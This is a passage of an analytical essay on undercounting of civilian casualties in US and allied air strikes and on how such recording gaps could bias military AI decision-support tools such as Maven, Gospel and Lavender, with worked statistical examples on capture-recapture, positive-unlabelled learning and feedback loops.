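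The gap is wider for injuries than for deaths. The coalition has confirmed 426 injured civilians, fewer than one for every three deaths. Airwars counts between 5,936 and 9,160, or about seven for every ten deaths. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026) reports more than 171,800 injuries and 72,200 deaths by March 2026 in Gaza, where hospitals register the wounded. The proportion of wounded differs between wars, but both counts for Iraq and Syria probably leave out many injured people. These omissions matter for any check on forecasts, because an American casualty estimate covers the wounded as well as the dead.

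Somalia has the largest ratio, but the official count is so small that one more death would change the ratio substantially. If Africa Command had acknowledged one more by February 2020, the ratio would have fallen from 36–70 to 24–46. At least 68 deaths would still have been missing from the official count.

### Yemen in 2025

The gap looks much smaller for the 2025 American campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement, which lasted seven weeks and included more than 1,000 strikes. The official toll is about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum. But the military had accepted only three of at least 30 incidents, and nearly all the deaths it counted came from the two deadliest, the bombing of Ras Isa port and a strike on a detention centre in Saada. If Airwars' minimum for Saada is close to the official figure, the other 27 or so incidents killed about 70 people, or two or three each.

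The Department of War may accept more incidents in Yemen, since on 1 February 2026 it was still assessing 15 others, all reported by outside organisations. Airwars had referred the three accepted incidents to the military, so the two counts do not independently confirm each other. The official figure can also be higher than Airwars's. The military accepted five deaths in a strike on Sanaa where Airwars had found three or four, but 80 at Ras Isa, where Airwars had found at least 84.

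The Department of War's annual report gives two sets of casualty figures for the Saada strike. The table lists 68 civilians killed and 47 injured, while the text below it gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The published total of 153 deaths uses the table's figures. With the text's figures, the total would be 132 killed and 264 injured. The table is more likely to be right, since its columns add up to the totals at the start of the report. Even so, the department published a discrepancy of 21 deaths in one of only three incidents.

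Wilkins (2026), in *Report Details 500+ Yemeni Civilian Casualties From 2023-25 US Airstrikes*, describes a count of more than 500 civilians killed or wounded in Yemen over 17 months. This count isn't directly comparable with the official 153, which excludes the wounded and covers a shorter period. The official total of killed and wounded for 2025 alone is 396.

The worldwide figure for 2025 is also 153, because the Department of War recorded no other civilian deaths from that year's operations. The figure leaves out everyone who died in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, as CBS News reported in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes government officials who called the annual report "sickening" and a "joke".

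### Corrections that arrive years later

Official totals also depend on when someone looks them up. On the night of 20 September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition published a video of the attack and described the houses as a car-bomb factory. Its own reviewers judged the report of civilian deaths credible on 30 October, but the four deaths were still missing from the public total for Iraq, then 76, when Khan and Gopal asked about the case more than a year later. A spokesman blamed "an administrative oversight".

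The coalition's overall count has kept rising. According to US Central Command (CENTCOM), it was at least 735 at the end of August 2017, 831 by that December and at least 1,059 by the end of June 2018. CENTCOM acknowledged that the June 2018 figure included 15 casualties that staff had previously left out by mistake. Some of the increase since then comes from later strikes and some from earlier ones. In its report on 2025, the Department of War added eight deaths and 14 injuries from a January 2018 operation at Al Baghdadi, Iraq.

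The same report added the teenage boy whom American forces killed at El Burr in Somalia on 1 April 2018, more than eight years earlier. The count for that strike may still be too low, because in 2020 Airwars' file on it included allegations that two civilian men had died.

Anyone who compares forecasts with outcomes therefore needs the latest version of each record. An analyst who used the first announcement would have recorded El Burr as a strike with no civilian deaths. The 2019 correction raised the count to two, and it is now three. Recent campaigns will tend to look better than older ones because outsiders have had less time to challenge the official findings.

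### Errors in the independent counts

Monitoring groups can count the same death twice if reports use different names for a village or give different dates. Airwars tries to prevent this by putting all accounts of an event into one file. The coalition classed three of the 185 reports it finished assessing in one month of 2017 as duplicates, which is some evidence that duplicates were uncommon. But it rejected 168 of the others, often because it could not match a report to a strike, and a reviewer who cannot tell which strike a report describes may not notice that it repeats another.

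Wrong attribution is a greater danger when many forces are fighting in the same place. The Muslim News' *Between 1000 to 9,600 Iraqi, Syrian civilians killed by US-led coalition* reports that the Associated Press used mortuary records and other evidence to estimate that all sides together killed at least 9,000 to 11,000 civilians in the battle of Mosul. A body in a mortuary does not show whose bomb or shell was responsible. Airwars leaves incidents out of its headline total when sources disagree about who was responsible, and in Iraq and Syria these "contested" incidents involve almost as many deaths as that total. If the coalition caused even a quarter of those deaths, Airwars' minimum is about 2,000 too low. On the other hand, another air force may have caused some of the "fair" incidents that local people blamed on the coalition.

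Assuming that victims were civilians raises the independent count whenever a dead man was a fighter but no source identified him as one. The military has tended to make the opposite mistake, so the true number of civilian men killed may often lie between the two counts.

That cannot explain the whole gap in Iraq and Syria. Airwars lists at least 1,729 children and 1,132 women among the likely dead. Together they come to 2,861, nearly twice the official toll for all civilians. Some women and older children did fight for the Islamic State, but far too few to account for the difference. For the official total to be right, about 82% of the deaths in Airwars' lowest estimate would have to be errors.

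Some reports of civilian casualties are false. General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in 2017 that such reports were "vastly inflated" and that critics often relied on "scant information phoned in or posted by questionable sources". Armed groups have reasons to invent deaths, and two sources may repeat the same false claim. Airwars has discounted 229 incidents in Iraq and Syria after finding new information, which suggests that it looks for mistakes, though nobody knows how many it has missed.

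A partisan source can also be right. In January 2018, a Somali news site that Africa Command considered sympathetic to al-Shabaab reported that American-backed forces had killed five children and a teacher at an Islamic school. The Intercept found that the command, in its internal files, rated the allegation credible but blamed al-Shabaab for using human shields. The command had not publicly acknowledged the deaths by February 2020.

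The close agreement about Ras Isa and Sanaa makes Airwars' figures slightly more credible. But the military had already accepted that civilians died in those strikes, so the agreement cannot show how many of Airwars' other incidents are false. Visiting the sites of a random sample of its "fair" incidents would give a better estimate.

The last problem is that some deaths are never publicly recorded. Khan and Gopal found that 13 strikes had killed 43 civilians in the centre of Qaiyara while the Islamic State ruled it. In one, a staircase collapsed on two children, Riam, aged eight, and Daoud, aged five. No public database had recorded their deaths. Khan was certain that at least two of the strikes the survey had found there matched incidents in Airwars' data. If both were among the 13 deadly strikes and there were no other matches, Airwars had recorded two of the 13, or about 15%. Woods told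 The New York Times that Airwars might be "significantly underreporting deaths in Iraq" because local reporting there was weak.

### Estimating deaths that no list contains

Statisticians can use two or more separately compiled lists of deaths to estimate how many deaths appear on none of them. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some of the fish in a lake, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

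Suppose that a hospital has a list of 60 deaths and a survey of relatives has 50, with 30 people on both. The hospital has recorded 30 of the survey's 50 deaths, or 60%. If it recorded the same share of all deaths, then its 60 names are 60% of the total:

*N* = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different people, so about 20 deaths are on neither.

This works only if being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose that 50 people die in a city, where each list includes 80% of deaths, and 100 die in remote villages, where each includes 20%. Each list then has 60 names, 40 from the city and 20 from the villages. The lists share 36 names, 32 from the city and 4 from the villages. The formula gives (60 × 60) / 36 = 100 deaths, but 150 people died. The estimate is too low because both lists are more likely to miss deaths in the villages. If analysts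 apply the formula to the city and the villages separately, they get the correct totals of 50 and 100.

Mistakes in matching names have the opposite effect. In the first example, if different spellings hide five of the 30 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 120.

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used three lists of people who died from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The Palestinian health ministry compiled one list from hospital records and another from an online survey. The third came from obituaries on social media. The study built on earlier work in which Airwars compared names it found online with the ministry's lists, according to Airwars' page on the study.

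With three lists, a death can appear in seven different combinations of them, and the researchers have to estimate the eighth group, the deaths on none. They fitted several statistical models with different assumptions about how the lists depended on one another. The models also allowed for personal characteristics that made someone more or less likely to be listed. The average across the models was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, according to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Gaza*. The share missing from its count was:

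1 − (37,877 / 64,260) ≈ 41%

The undercount would be 32% at one end of the confidence interval and 52% at the other. A later study estimated it at 34.7% after 15 months of war.

Three lists allow a better estimate than two, but some people may have had almost no chance of appearing on any of them. If a bomb buried a whole family, there may have been no hospital record and no surviving relative to fill in a survey or write an obituary. The models cannot fully correct for that. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine points out that the estimate also leaves out deaths from hunger, disease and lost medical care. The estimate includes fighters, whom Israeli intelligence has tracked in a separate database.

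The 41% differs from the American gaps because the official count in Gaza comes from the health ministry of the territory under attack. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites several studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry, which critics have accused of exaggerating. Even with access to hospital records, the ministry seems to have missed about two deaths in five. A military that reviews strikes from the air, or a monitoring group that reads the news from abroad, is unlikely to miss fewer.

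### What the gap measures

If *I* is an independent count, *T* the official tally and *H* the number of civilians really hurt, then:

*I* − *T* = (*H* − *T*) − (*H* − *I*)

The gap between the official and independent counts equals the official undercount minus the independent one. When a monitoring group also misses people, as Airwars did in Qaiyara, the gap is smaller than the true undercount. If the group counts fighters as civilians or blames the wrong air force often enough, the gap is larger than the true undercount. In Iraq and Syria, the ground survey and the number of women and children killed make it very unlikely that such errors explain most of the gap.

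None of these totals includes a forecast, so they cannot by themselves show that planners underestimated the harm. Planners can forecast the deaths from a strike exactly even if reviewers later accept none of them.

Khan and Gopal found an Islamic State target nearby in about a third of the strikes that killed civilians, and planners may have foreseen those deaths and accepted them. In about half of the strikes, the reporters could find no such target. Planners who bombed a family home because they thought it belonged to fighters would probably have forecast few or no civilian casualties.

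American limits at the time also suggest that planners underestimated civilian harm. All the sampled strikes took place before the end of 2016, when the rules loosened, and until then the NCV was zero for most targets. If forecasts had been accurate and commanders had kept to that limit, coalition strikes should rarely have killed civilians, but about one in five of those in the sample did. This is only indirect evidence of underestimates, because an NCV of zero did not rule out every strike that might hurt civilians. To measure the error, researchers would need the planners' original estimates for the coalition strikes among the 103, which are not public.

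## How gaps in the record pass into AI tools

Errors in casualty records can affect an AI decision-support system even if its developers never train it on those records. Planners may give the system the same population figures and no-strike lists that they use for their own estimates, and commanders may judge it by the official count of civilian deaths. Analysts can also pass on their mistakes when they label images for training. No public evidence shows that any armed force has used civilian harm assessments to train a system in service. If one did so without correcting for missing cases, the system would rate strikes as safest where civilian deaths are least likely to be recorded.

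### What AI does in targeting

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that military AI includes several kinds of software, and that a weakness in one kind may not affect the others. A program that predicts civilian deaths needs either a record of such deaths or a formula to use instead, while one that finds trucks in drone video does not need that record.

In the earlier warehouse example, object-detection software might find trucks at the gate. Data-fusion software could then show them on one map with satellite images and intercepted phone calls, and another program might propose the warehouse as a target because the building resembles known rocket storage sites. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) also describes tools that help commanders choose a weapon by weighing its effectiveness, the location and the likely civilian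 damage. Other tools simulate the effects of a strike, though few details are public.

Wood and colleagues report that companies also advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for writing briefings and reports. A summary can mislead a commander by leaving something out, without changing any figure. At Hawija, for example, a summary might have omitted the CIA's warning about the neighbourhood beside the factory.

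Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that AI decision support systems can be used in every phase of targeting, from setting goals to assessing the attack. They also note that a false identification by such a system causes harm only if a person acts on it. How well that person can prevent harm depends on how much time and independent evidence they have.

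Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute and released in July 2026, illustrates the problem by following a fictional strike through six stages: data collection, surveillance, identification, target selection, the strike itself and the assessment afterwards. Software flags trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which a program translates as "launching soon". The translator who could check it is unavailable. Another program links the phone to a 30-year-old man and rates the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it.

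The analyst may treat the translated text and the score as separate evidence, but the score depends partly on social media posts that software has also translated. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% belief that the man is a fighter, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three software outputs then point to him, and each is three times as likely to appear for a fighter as for a civilian. If the outputs are independent, the odds become:

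(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%. If the second and third outputs only repeat information in the first, the odds rise to just 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has described such systems as "chained together", with the flaws of one feeding into the next. The story is invented and cannot show how often this happens, but Airwars notes that armed forces already use the technology it describes.

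### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the data from a single drone. The first models reached analysts in the war against the Islamic State in December 2017. A week into combat trials, the models identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

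The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and intelligence from imagery, took over this part of Maven in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that detects, identifies and characterises objects in images and video. The achievements it lists for Maven include improving accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That claim is about finding objects, and a model could find every vehicle on a road without indicating whether the people inside were civilians.

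The Maven Smart System, a separate platform built by the software company Palantir, combines these detections with other intelligence. Its map marks potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue boxes, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Officers then decide what to do.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. "Helped" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map, so the figure does not show how many targets the software found. At that pace, an error in the shared data that affected one target in a thousand would affect 13 targets in 38 days.

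The Pentagon is also changing the language models it uses. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks and had begun to deploy other advanced models tuned for military use. Commanders may therefore learn little about a replacement model from tests of its predecessor's summaries or advice.

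### What is known about the training data

Maven's detection models learned from images that people had labelled. Allen reported that the first training sets needed more than 150,000 labelled images, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. In October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent some of this labelling to CrowdFlower, whose online workers identified the objects in the images. The Intercept (2019) found that the workers did not know they were helping Google or the military.

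The early training footage came from American wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that the models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Allen described developers adjusting their models with advice from analysts in the war against the Islamic State. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, American drones had gathered more than four million hours of video in the Middle East by 2019, though that figure includes footage developers didn't use for training.

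Somalia has one of the widest gaps between official and independent casualty counts, but that gap did not necessarily pass into Maven's models. A model can learn what a truck looks like from Somali video without any information on who died there. A separate weakness is that the footage seldom shows people under roofs. A man at a fruit stall under a tarpaulin is hard to label in the video, just as he is hard to count after a strike.

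NGA has since generated millions of labels. It also plans to make training labels from more of its analysts' "structured observations" (standardised notes on what an image shows) and to explore artificial images. The agency does not mention civilian harm assessments as a source of training data, and neither do the other public accounts of Maven.

That silence is only weak evidence, because armed forces often keep their training data secret, as Viveros Álvarez, a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI, notes on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog. There are also practical reasons to doubt that anyone has used the American assessments for training on a large scale. The older forms recorded little about what had gone wrong. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified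 data, and that secure computing power is scarce. Commands must now collect standard data on each case, which would make such training easier if they keep the database running.

### Mistakes in analysts' labels

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* explains that in supervised learning, developers adjust a model until it reproduces labels that people have given it. The labels therefore serve as the truth during training, which matters little for a label such as "truck" but much more for "fighter".

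Suppose drone video shows 1,000 men near a front line, 300 of them fighters. Analysts label all 300 correctly, but they also label 280 of the 700 civilians as fighters because those men are travelling in groups or moving at night. A model that copies these labels perfectly will classify 580 men as fighters, nearly half of them civilians. If developers test it on other video labelled by the same analysts, it will seem to make no mistakes.

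Careless labelling errors do less damage than a shared assumption. If tired workers confuse trucks and buses at random, many of the mistakes cancel out over a million images. A shared assumption skews the labels in one direction, so adding more labels makes the model more consistent but not more accurate. If judgements like the task force's at Tokhar became labels, the model would classify night-time crowds near a front line as military in every village it scanned.

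Viveros Álvarez warns that biased data could lead a system to classify all civilian men as combatants. In the Airwars story, software labels four people loading boxes as military-aged males from their size and gait. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. Drone operations reportedly drew on the scores, probably alongside other intelligence.

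If software wrongly labelled a civilian man as a fighter, planners would leave him out of the civilian casualty estimate, and reviewers who trusted the label would later record him as an enemy death. Maven is publicly known to use labels made by people, but it is not clear from the available accounts whether these include judgements about who is a fighter.

### Old population and no-strike data

Software can repeat an old error without any training. The Level 5 formula uses a population density, and a program that takes it from the regional table will produce the same underestimate as an analyst with a calculator, but can do so faster and for more houses. For the house with 60 displaced people in the earlier example, both would predict one casualty instead of four.

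A model trained on past estimates would have the same problem, but it would be harder to see. Its developers might report that it matched certified analysts in 98% of cases, which would show only that it had copied the analysts' assumptions about who lives where.

The no-strike zones on a Maven map also depend on someone entering the right places. A clinic that nobody entered has no blue box, and an officer may take that to mean somebody has checked. The Arab Reform Initiative attributes the strike on the school at Minab to data that still listed the site as military, though it had become a separate school by 2016. An outdated entry can cause such a mistake whether or not AI selects the target.

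AI could also reduce these errors. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that monitors the area around a target and alerts the crew when more people appear, as well as software that detects changes since the collateral damage estimate. These tools could detect the passers-by whom the American method leaves out. David Deptula, a retired general who opposed strict casualty limits, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraces AI tools for balancing such factors, though he thought policy had held planners back more than technology had.

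An alert system can count only the people its sensors detect. It might have detected the pedestrians near a car in Wadi Hajar, but probably not the families on the lower floors in Mosul al-Jadida. If crews treated the absence of an alert as proof that a building was empty, the software could make them more likely to miss people inside.

### Training on recorded casualties

Now suppose that developers do train a model on official outcomes, so that it can predict which strikes will harm civilians. Let *x* stand for everything the model knows about a strike, such as the location, the weapon and the time of day. Let *p*(*x*) be the true chance that the strike harms civilians and *e*(*x*) the recording probability for that harm. If there are no false reports, the chance that the record shows harm is:

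*P*(recorded harm given *x*) = *e*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

With enough data, the model learns the product of the true risk of civilian harm, *p*(*x*), and the probability that the harm is recorded. If the recording probability were the same everywhere, the model would underestimate every risk by the same factor but still rank the strikes correctly. When the recording probability varies, the ranking can be wrong too.

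In a hypothetical example, two areas have 1,000 strikes each, and 20% of the strikes in each area harm civilians. Area A has local reporters and open roads that drones can film. Area B is a crowded district under enemy control, where few people can report a death and most of the victims are indoors. The official record includes 60% of the harmful strikes in A and 5% of those in B. A model trained on that record learns a risk of 12% for A and 1% for B.

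A planner who trusts the model moves 500 strikes from A to B:

| | Area A | Area B | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes before the move | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strikes that harm civilians | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful strikes in the record | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Strikes after the move | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Strikes that harm civilians | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Harmful strikes in the record | 60 | 15 | 75 |

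The recorded number of harmful strikes falls by 42%, but the real number does not change. If B were more dangerous, with a true risk of 40%, the same move would raise the real number from 600 to 700 while the recorded number fell from 140 to 90.

A recording probability of 5% is low but plausible. By February 2020 the American military had acknowledged one incident of civilian harm in Somalia, where Airwars had counted 31. The difference between the areas is realistic too, since RAND and CNA found that military sources detect small incidents in the open much better than harm from strikes on buildings. A model trained on such records could learn to underestimate the risk to civilians of bombing a house, and to rate hitting a car on an empty road as relatively dangerous.

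If records show civilian harm in 1% of strikes, the true risk could be 20% with 5% of cases recorded, 2% with half of cases recorded, or 1% with every case recorded. More records of the same kind, even from a million strikes, would measure the 1% more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

The formula also assumes that nobody records harm that did not happen. If reviewers wrongly accept reports about a share *f*(*x*) of harmless strikes, the model learns:

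*e*(*x*)*p*(*x*) + *f*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))

False reports could by chance offset some of the missing ones. If reviewers accepted false reports of harm for 2% of the harmless strikes in B, the recorded rate there would be 2.6%, still far below the true rate of 20%. Reviewers probably accepted few false reports, because they often demanded positive proof from a military source.

Khan found that the military often missed victims even in the cases it accepted. A model trained on these records to predict the number of casualties would therefore have data with too few harmful strikes and too few victims in many of them.

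### Judging a tool by the official count

Developers normally hold back part of their data to test a model on cases it has not seen. This test does not reveal the error if the held-back cases come from the same official record. In the example, the model predicts recorded harm in 12% of the strikes in A and 1% of those in B, and both figures will match the held-back records.

A better model may even get a worse Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower is better. The table compares the model trained on official records with one that gives the true risk in both areas.

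| Model's prediction | Score against official records | Score against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12% in A and 1% in B | 0.058 | 0.181 |
| 20% in both areas | 0.079 | 0.160 |

Developers with only the official records would choose the first model. They would conclude that the second exaggerated the danger, because it predicted 400 harmful strikes and the records contained 130.

The same mistake can make a tool appear to reduce civilian harm even if the tool has never used casualty data. Suppose a command starts using object-detection software in the year it cuts the staff who assess civilian harm. If the probability that harm is recorded falls from 60% to 30%, recorded harm halves even though no fewer civilians are hurt, and officials could credit the software. This is plausible, given the staff losses that the Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2026.

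A fair comparison also requires a list of the strikes in which AI played a part. Airwars reports that when it asked US Central Command about a strike that had killed a civilian, the command said it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted. If the command cannot tell which strikes were AI-assisted, it cannot compare the civilian harm they caused with the harm from other strikes, however good its casualty records are.

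It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used official casualty counts to approve or reject an AI tool. NGA has run a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models, but the programme's public description covers the models' robustness and reliability, not what happens to civilians when forces use them.

### What machine-learning research can correct

Researchers have developed corrections for similar gaps in court, hospital and police records. These corrections can help, but each depends on an assumption about how likely harm is to be recorded, which no one can confirm from the strike records alone.

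*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) considers judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if the judge releases them. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the data. An algorithm trained only on released defendants can therefore make wrong predictions about the people judges detained.

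Air strikes have the same problem, because the military sees an outcome only when it carries out a strike. If commanders cancel attacks near schools whenever a drone crew sees children, the strikes that remain may harm few people. A model trained on those strikes without data on the checks could predict that bombing near schools is safe. If planners then relied on the model and dropped the checks, its predictions would be wrong.

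Lakkaraju and colleagues compared algorithms with human judges using the cases of lenient judges, who release more people and so leave more outcomes to observe. Their method requires strict and lenient judges to receive similar cases, as happens when courts assign cases at random. Commanders also differ in how much risk they accept, but they do not receive strikes at random. The method also assumes that the court knows which released defendants missed a hearing. The equivalent assumption for air strikes is that *e*(*x*) = 1 for every strike that went ahead, which is false for the American records.

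Another field, learning from positive and unlabelled data, deals with missing cases. Hospital records, for example, may identify patients diagnosed with diabetes, while the other patients include both people without diabetes and people with undiagnosed diabetes. In strike data, the accepted incidents are the positive cases. All other strikes are unlabelled, because the lack of a record does not prove that nobody was hurt.

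Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assumed that every positive case has the same chance, *c*, of being labeled. Under that assumption, dividing the model's prediction by *c* gives the true risk. In the two-area example, the record includes 130 of 400 harmful strikes, so the average chance of being recorded is 32.5%. Dividing by 32.5% gives a risk of 37% in A and 3% in B. These estimates imply the correct total of about 400 harmful strikes, but the estimated risk in A is still twelve times that in B.

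One of their methods estimates *c* by averaging the model's predictions for known positive cases. This works if the data are enough to determine which cases are positive. Strike data could rarely meet that condition, because two attacks that look identical beforehand can have different results. In A, the model predicts 12% for every strike, so the method would estimate *c* at 12% instead of 60%, and the corrected risk would be 100%.

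Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2019) allowed the recording probability, *e*(*x*), to vary in *Beyond the Selected Completely at Random Assumption for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*. If analysts know *e*(*x*), they can give each recorded incident a weight of 1/*e*(*x*). Each of the 10 recorded incidents in B then counts as 20 harmful strikes, which gives the correct total of 200. To keep the total at 1,000 strikes, the method also subtracts 19 harmless strikes for each recorded incident, which reduces the 990 strikes with no record of harm to 800.

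This correction is only as good as the figure for *e*(*x*):

| Assumed recording probability | Estimated risk in A | Estimated risk in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in both areas | 12% | 1% |
| 32.5% in both areas | 37% | 3% |
| 60% in A and 10% in B | 20% | 10% |
| 60% in A and 5% in B, the true values | 20% | 20% |
| 60% in A and 2.5% in B | 20% | 40% |

Even with the right value, an estimate from 10 recorded incidents is uncertain. Random variation could easily produce from 4 to 16 incidents in B, which would give a corrected risk of 8% to 32%. If the recording probability is zero, as it may be for strikes that no one logged and no one survived, weighting cannot recover the missing cases.

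Analysts can try to estimate *e*(*x*) and *p*(*x*) together if they know of something that affects the recording of harm but not the harm itself. Mobile-phone coverage affects recording, because witnesses need it to post reports, but it is often better in towns, where a bomb is also more likely to hit someone. A model that did not account for this would confuse the two effects. Ground surveys or separately compiled lists of incidents are a more direct source for *e*(*x*), if they include places like B.

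### Feedback between predictions and records

A model's predictions can also change the data it later learns from. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a predictive policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested drug use was fairly widespread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to the districts where police had already recorded most drug crime. Officers in those districts would then find more offences, which would seem to confirm the forecast.

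Targeting could produce the opposite pattern, since planners who use a risk model would direct strikes to places with little recorded harm. A closer parallel with policing is how a command assigns its reviewers. Suppose the whole staff could record 65% of the harm in an area if they all worked on it, and each area's recording probability is proportional to its share of the staff. With 12 reviewers on A for every one on B, the probabilities are 60% and 5%, as in the example. The record then shows 120 incidents in A and 10 in B. If the command divides the next year's staff in proportion to these figures, it will again assign 12 reviewers to A for every one to B. The imbalance will continue every year the command does this, even though the two areas are equally dangerous.

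A small real difference can grow in the same way. If the staff begin with an equal split but A has 10% more harmful strikes, A's share will rise to 72% after ten rounds and 92% after 25. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed that an algorithm can keep sending police to one district in this way, almost regardless of the true crime rates. Reports from residents slowed the effect in the paper's model but did not always prevent it. Reports from journalists and monitoring groups might similarly help a military whose reviewers are looking in the wrong places.

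Labels could create another feedback loop. If software classifies a gathering as fighters and a strike kills them, reviewers may record enemy deaths without checking who they were. Developers could then use the video as a confirmed example of fighters gathering. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the task force's report that it killed 85 "fighters" at Tokhar is the kind of record that could give such a video a false label.

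Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some incidents from heavily patrolled districts before updating the algorithm. The equivalent here would be to keep one in twelve of A's recorded incidents, which would leave 10 in each area and correctly reflect their equal risk. Analysts would need to know only the ratio of the two recording probabilities, which may be easier to estimate than the probabilities themselves. But 10 harmful strikes in each area would still be a twentieth of the true number, so the correction could help a planner compare the two areas but not judge whether a strike in either would be proportionate.

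## Automated casualty estimates in Gaza

Gaza is the best-documented case of a military using software to estimate how many civilians are in the buildings it plans to bomb. In the war that began in October 2023, Israeli officers often inferred the number of people in a house from mobile-phone activity in its neighbourhood. Most public information about this comes from intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously, first to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news website, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, and later to The New York Times. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of their account.

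### Gospel and Lavender

The two best-known Israeli systems mainly propose targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community of how the military chose its targets. One former officer said that a person looks over each of Gospel's targets but doesn't need to spend long on it.

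Evidence for Gospel's existence and speed comes from public statements as well as anonymous sources. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that it was using the system to "produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said in an earlier interview that an AI "machine" produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. Before that, the military had sometimes found only 50 a year there. By its own count, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, or about 430 a day.

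+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relied on six anonymous intelligence officers, describes a program that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant. Developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave examples of these characteristics in a 2021 book that does not name Lavender. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

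Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably learns from positive and unlabelled data, the approach the previous section illustrated with undiagnosed diabetes. Known militants would be the positive cases and everyone else would be unlabelled. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes a simpler process, in which people choose the attributes of a Hamas member and software finds everyone who matches. If the attributes were only "male", "of fighting age" and "connected to somebody in Hamas", a match would be weak evidence that someone was a lawful target.

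The IDF denies both versions. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, who presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology.

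Lavender's training data may also have contained the kind of labelling errors described in the previous section. This claim comes from a single anonymous source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He told +972 Magazine that the data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model that learned from their phone habits would be more likely to flag other civilians with similar habits.

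### The reported error rate and the 20-second check

According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that it had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The military then allowed officers to act on Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. Lavender's list had 37,000 names at its peak. The Guardian reported the same figure, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, but the Guardian's intelligence sources may have been the same people as +972's.

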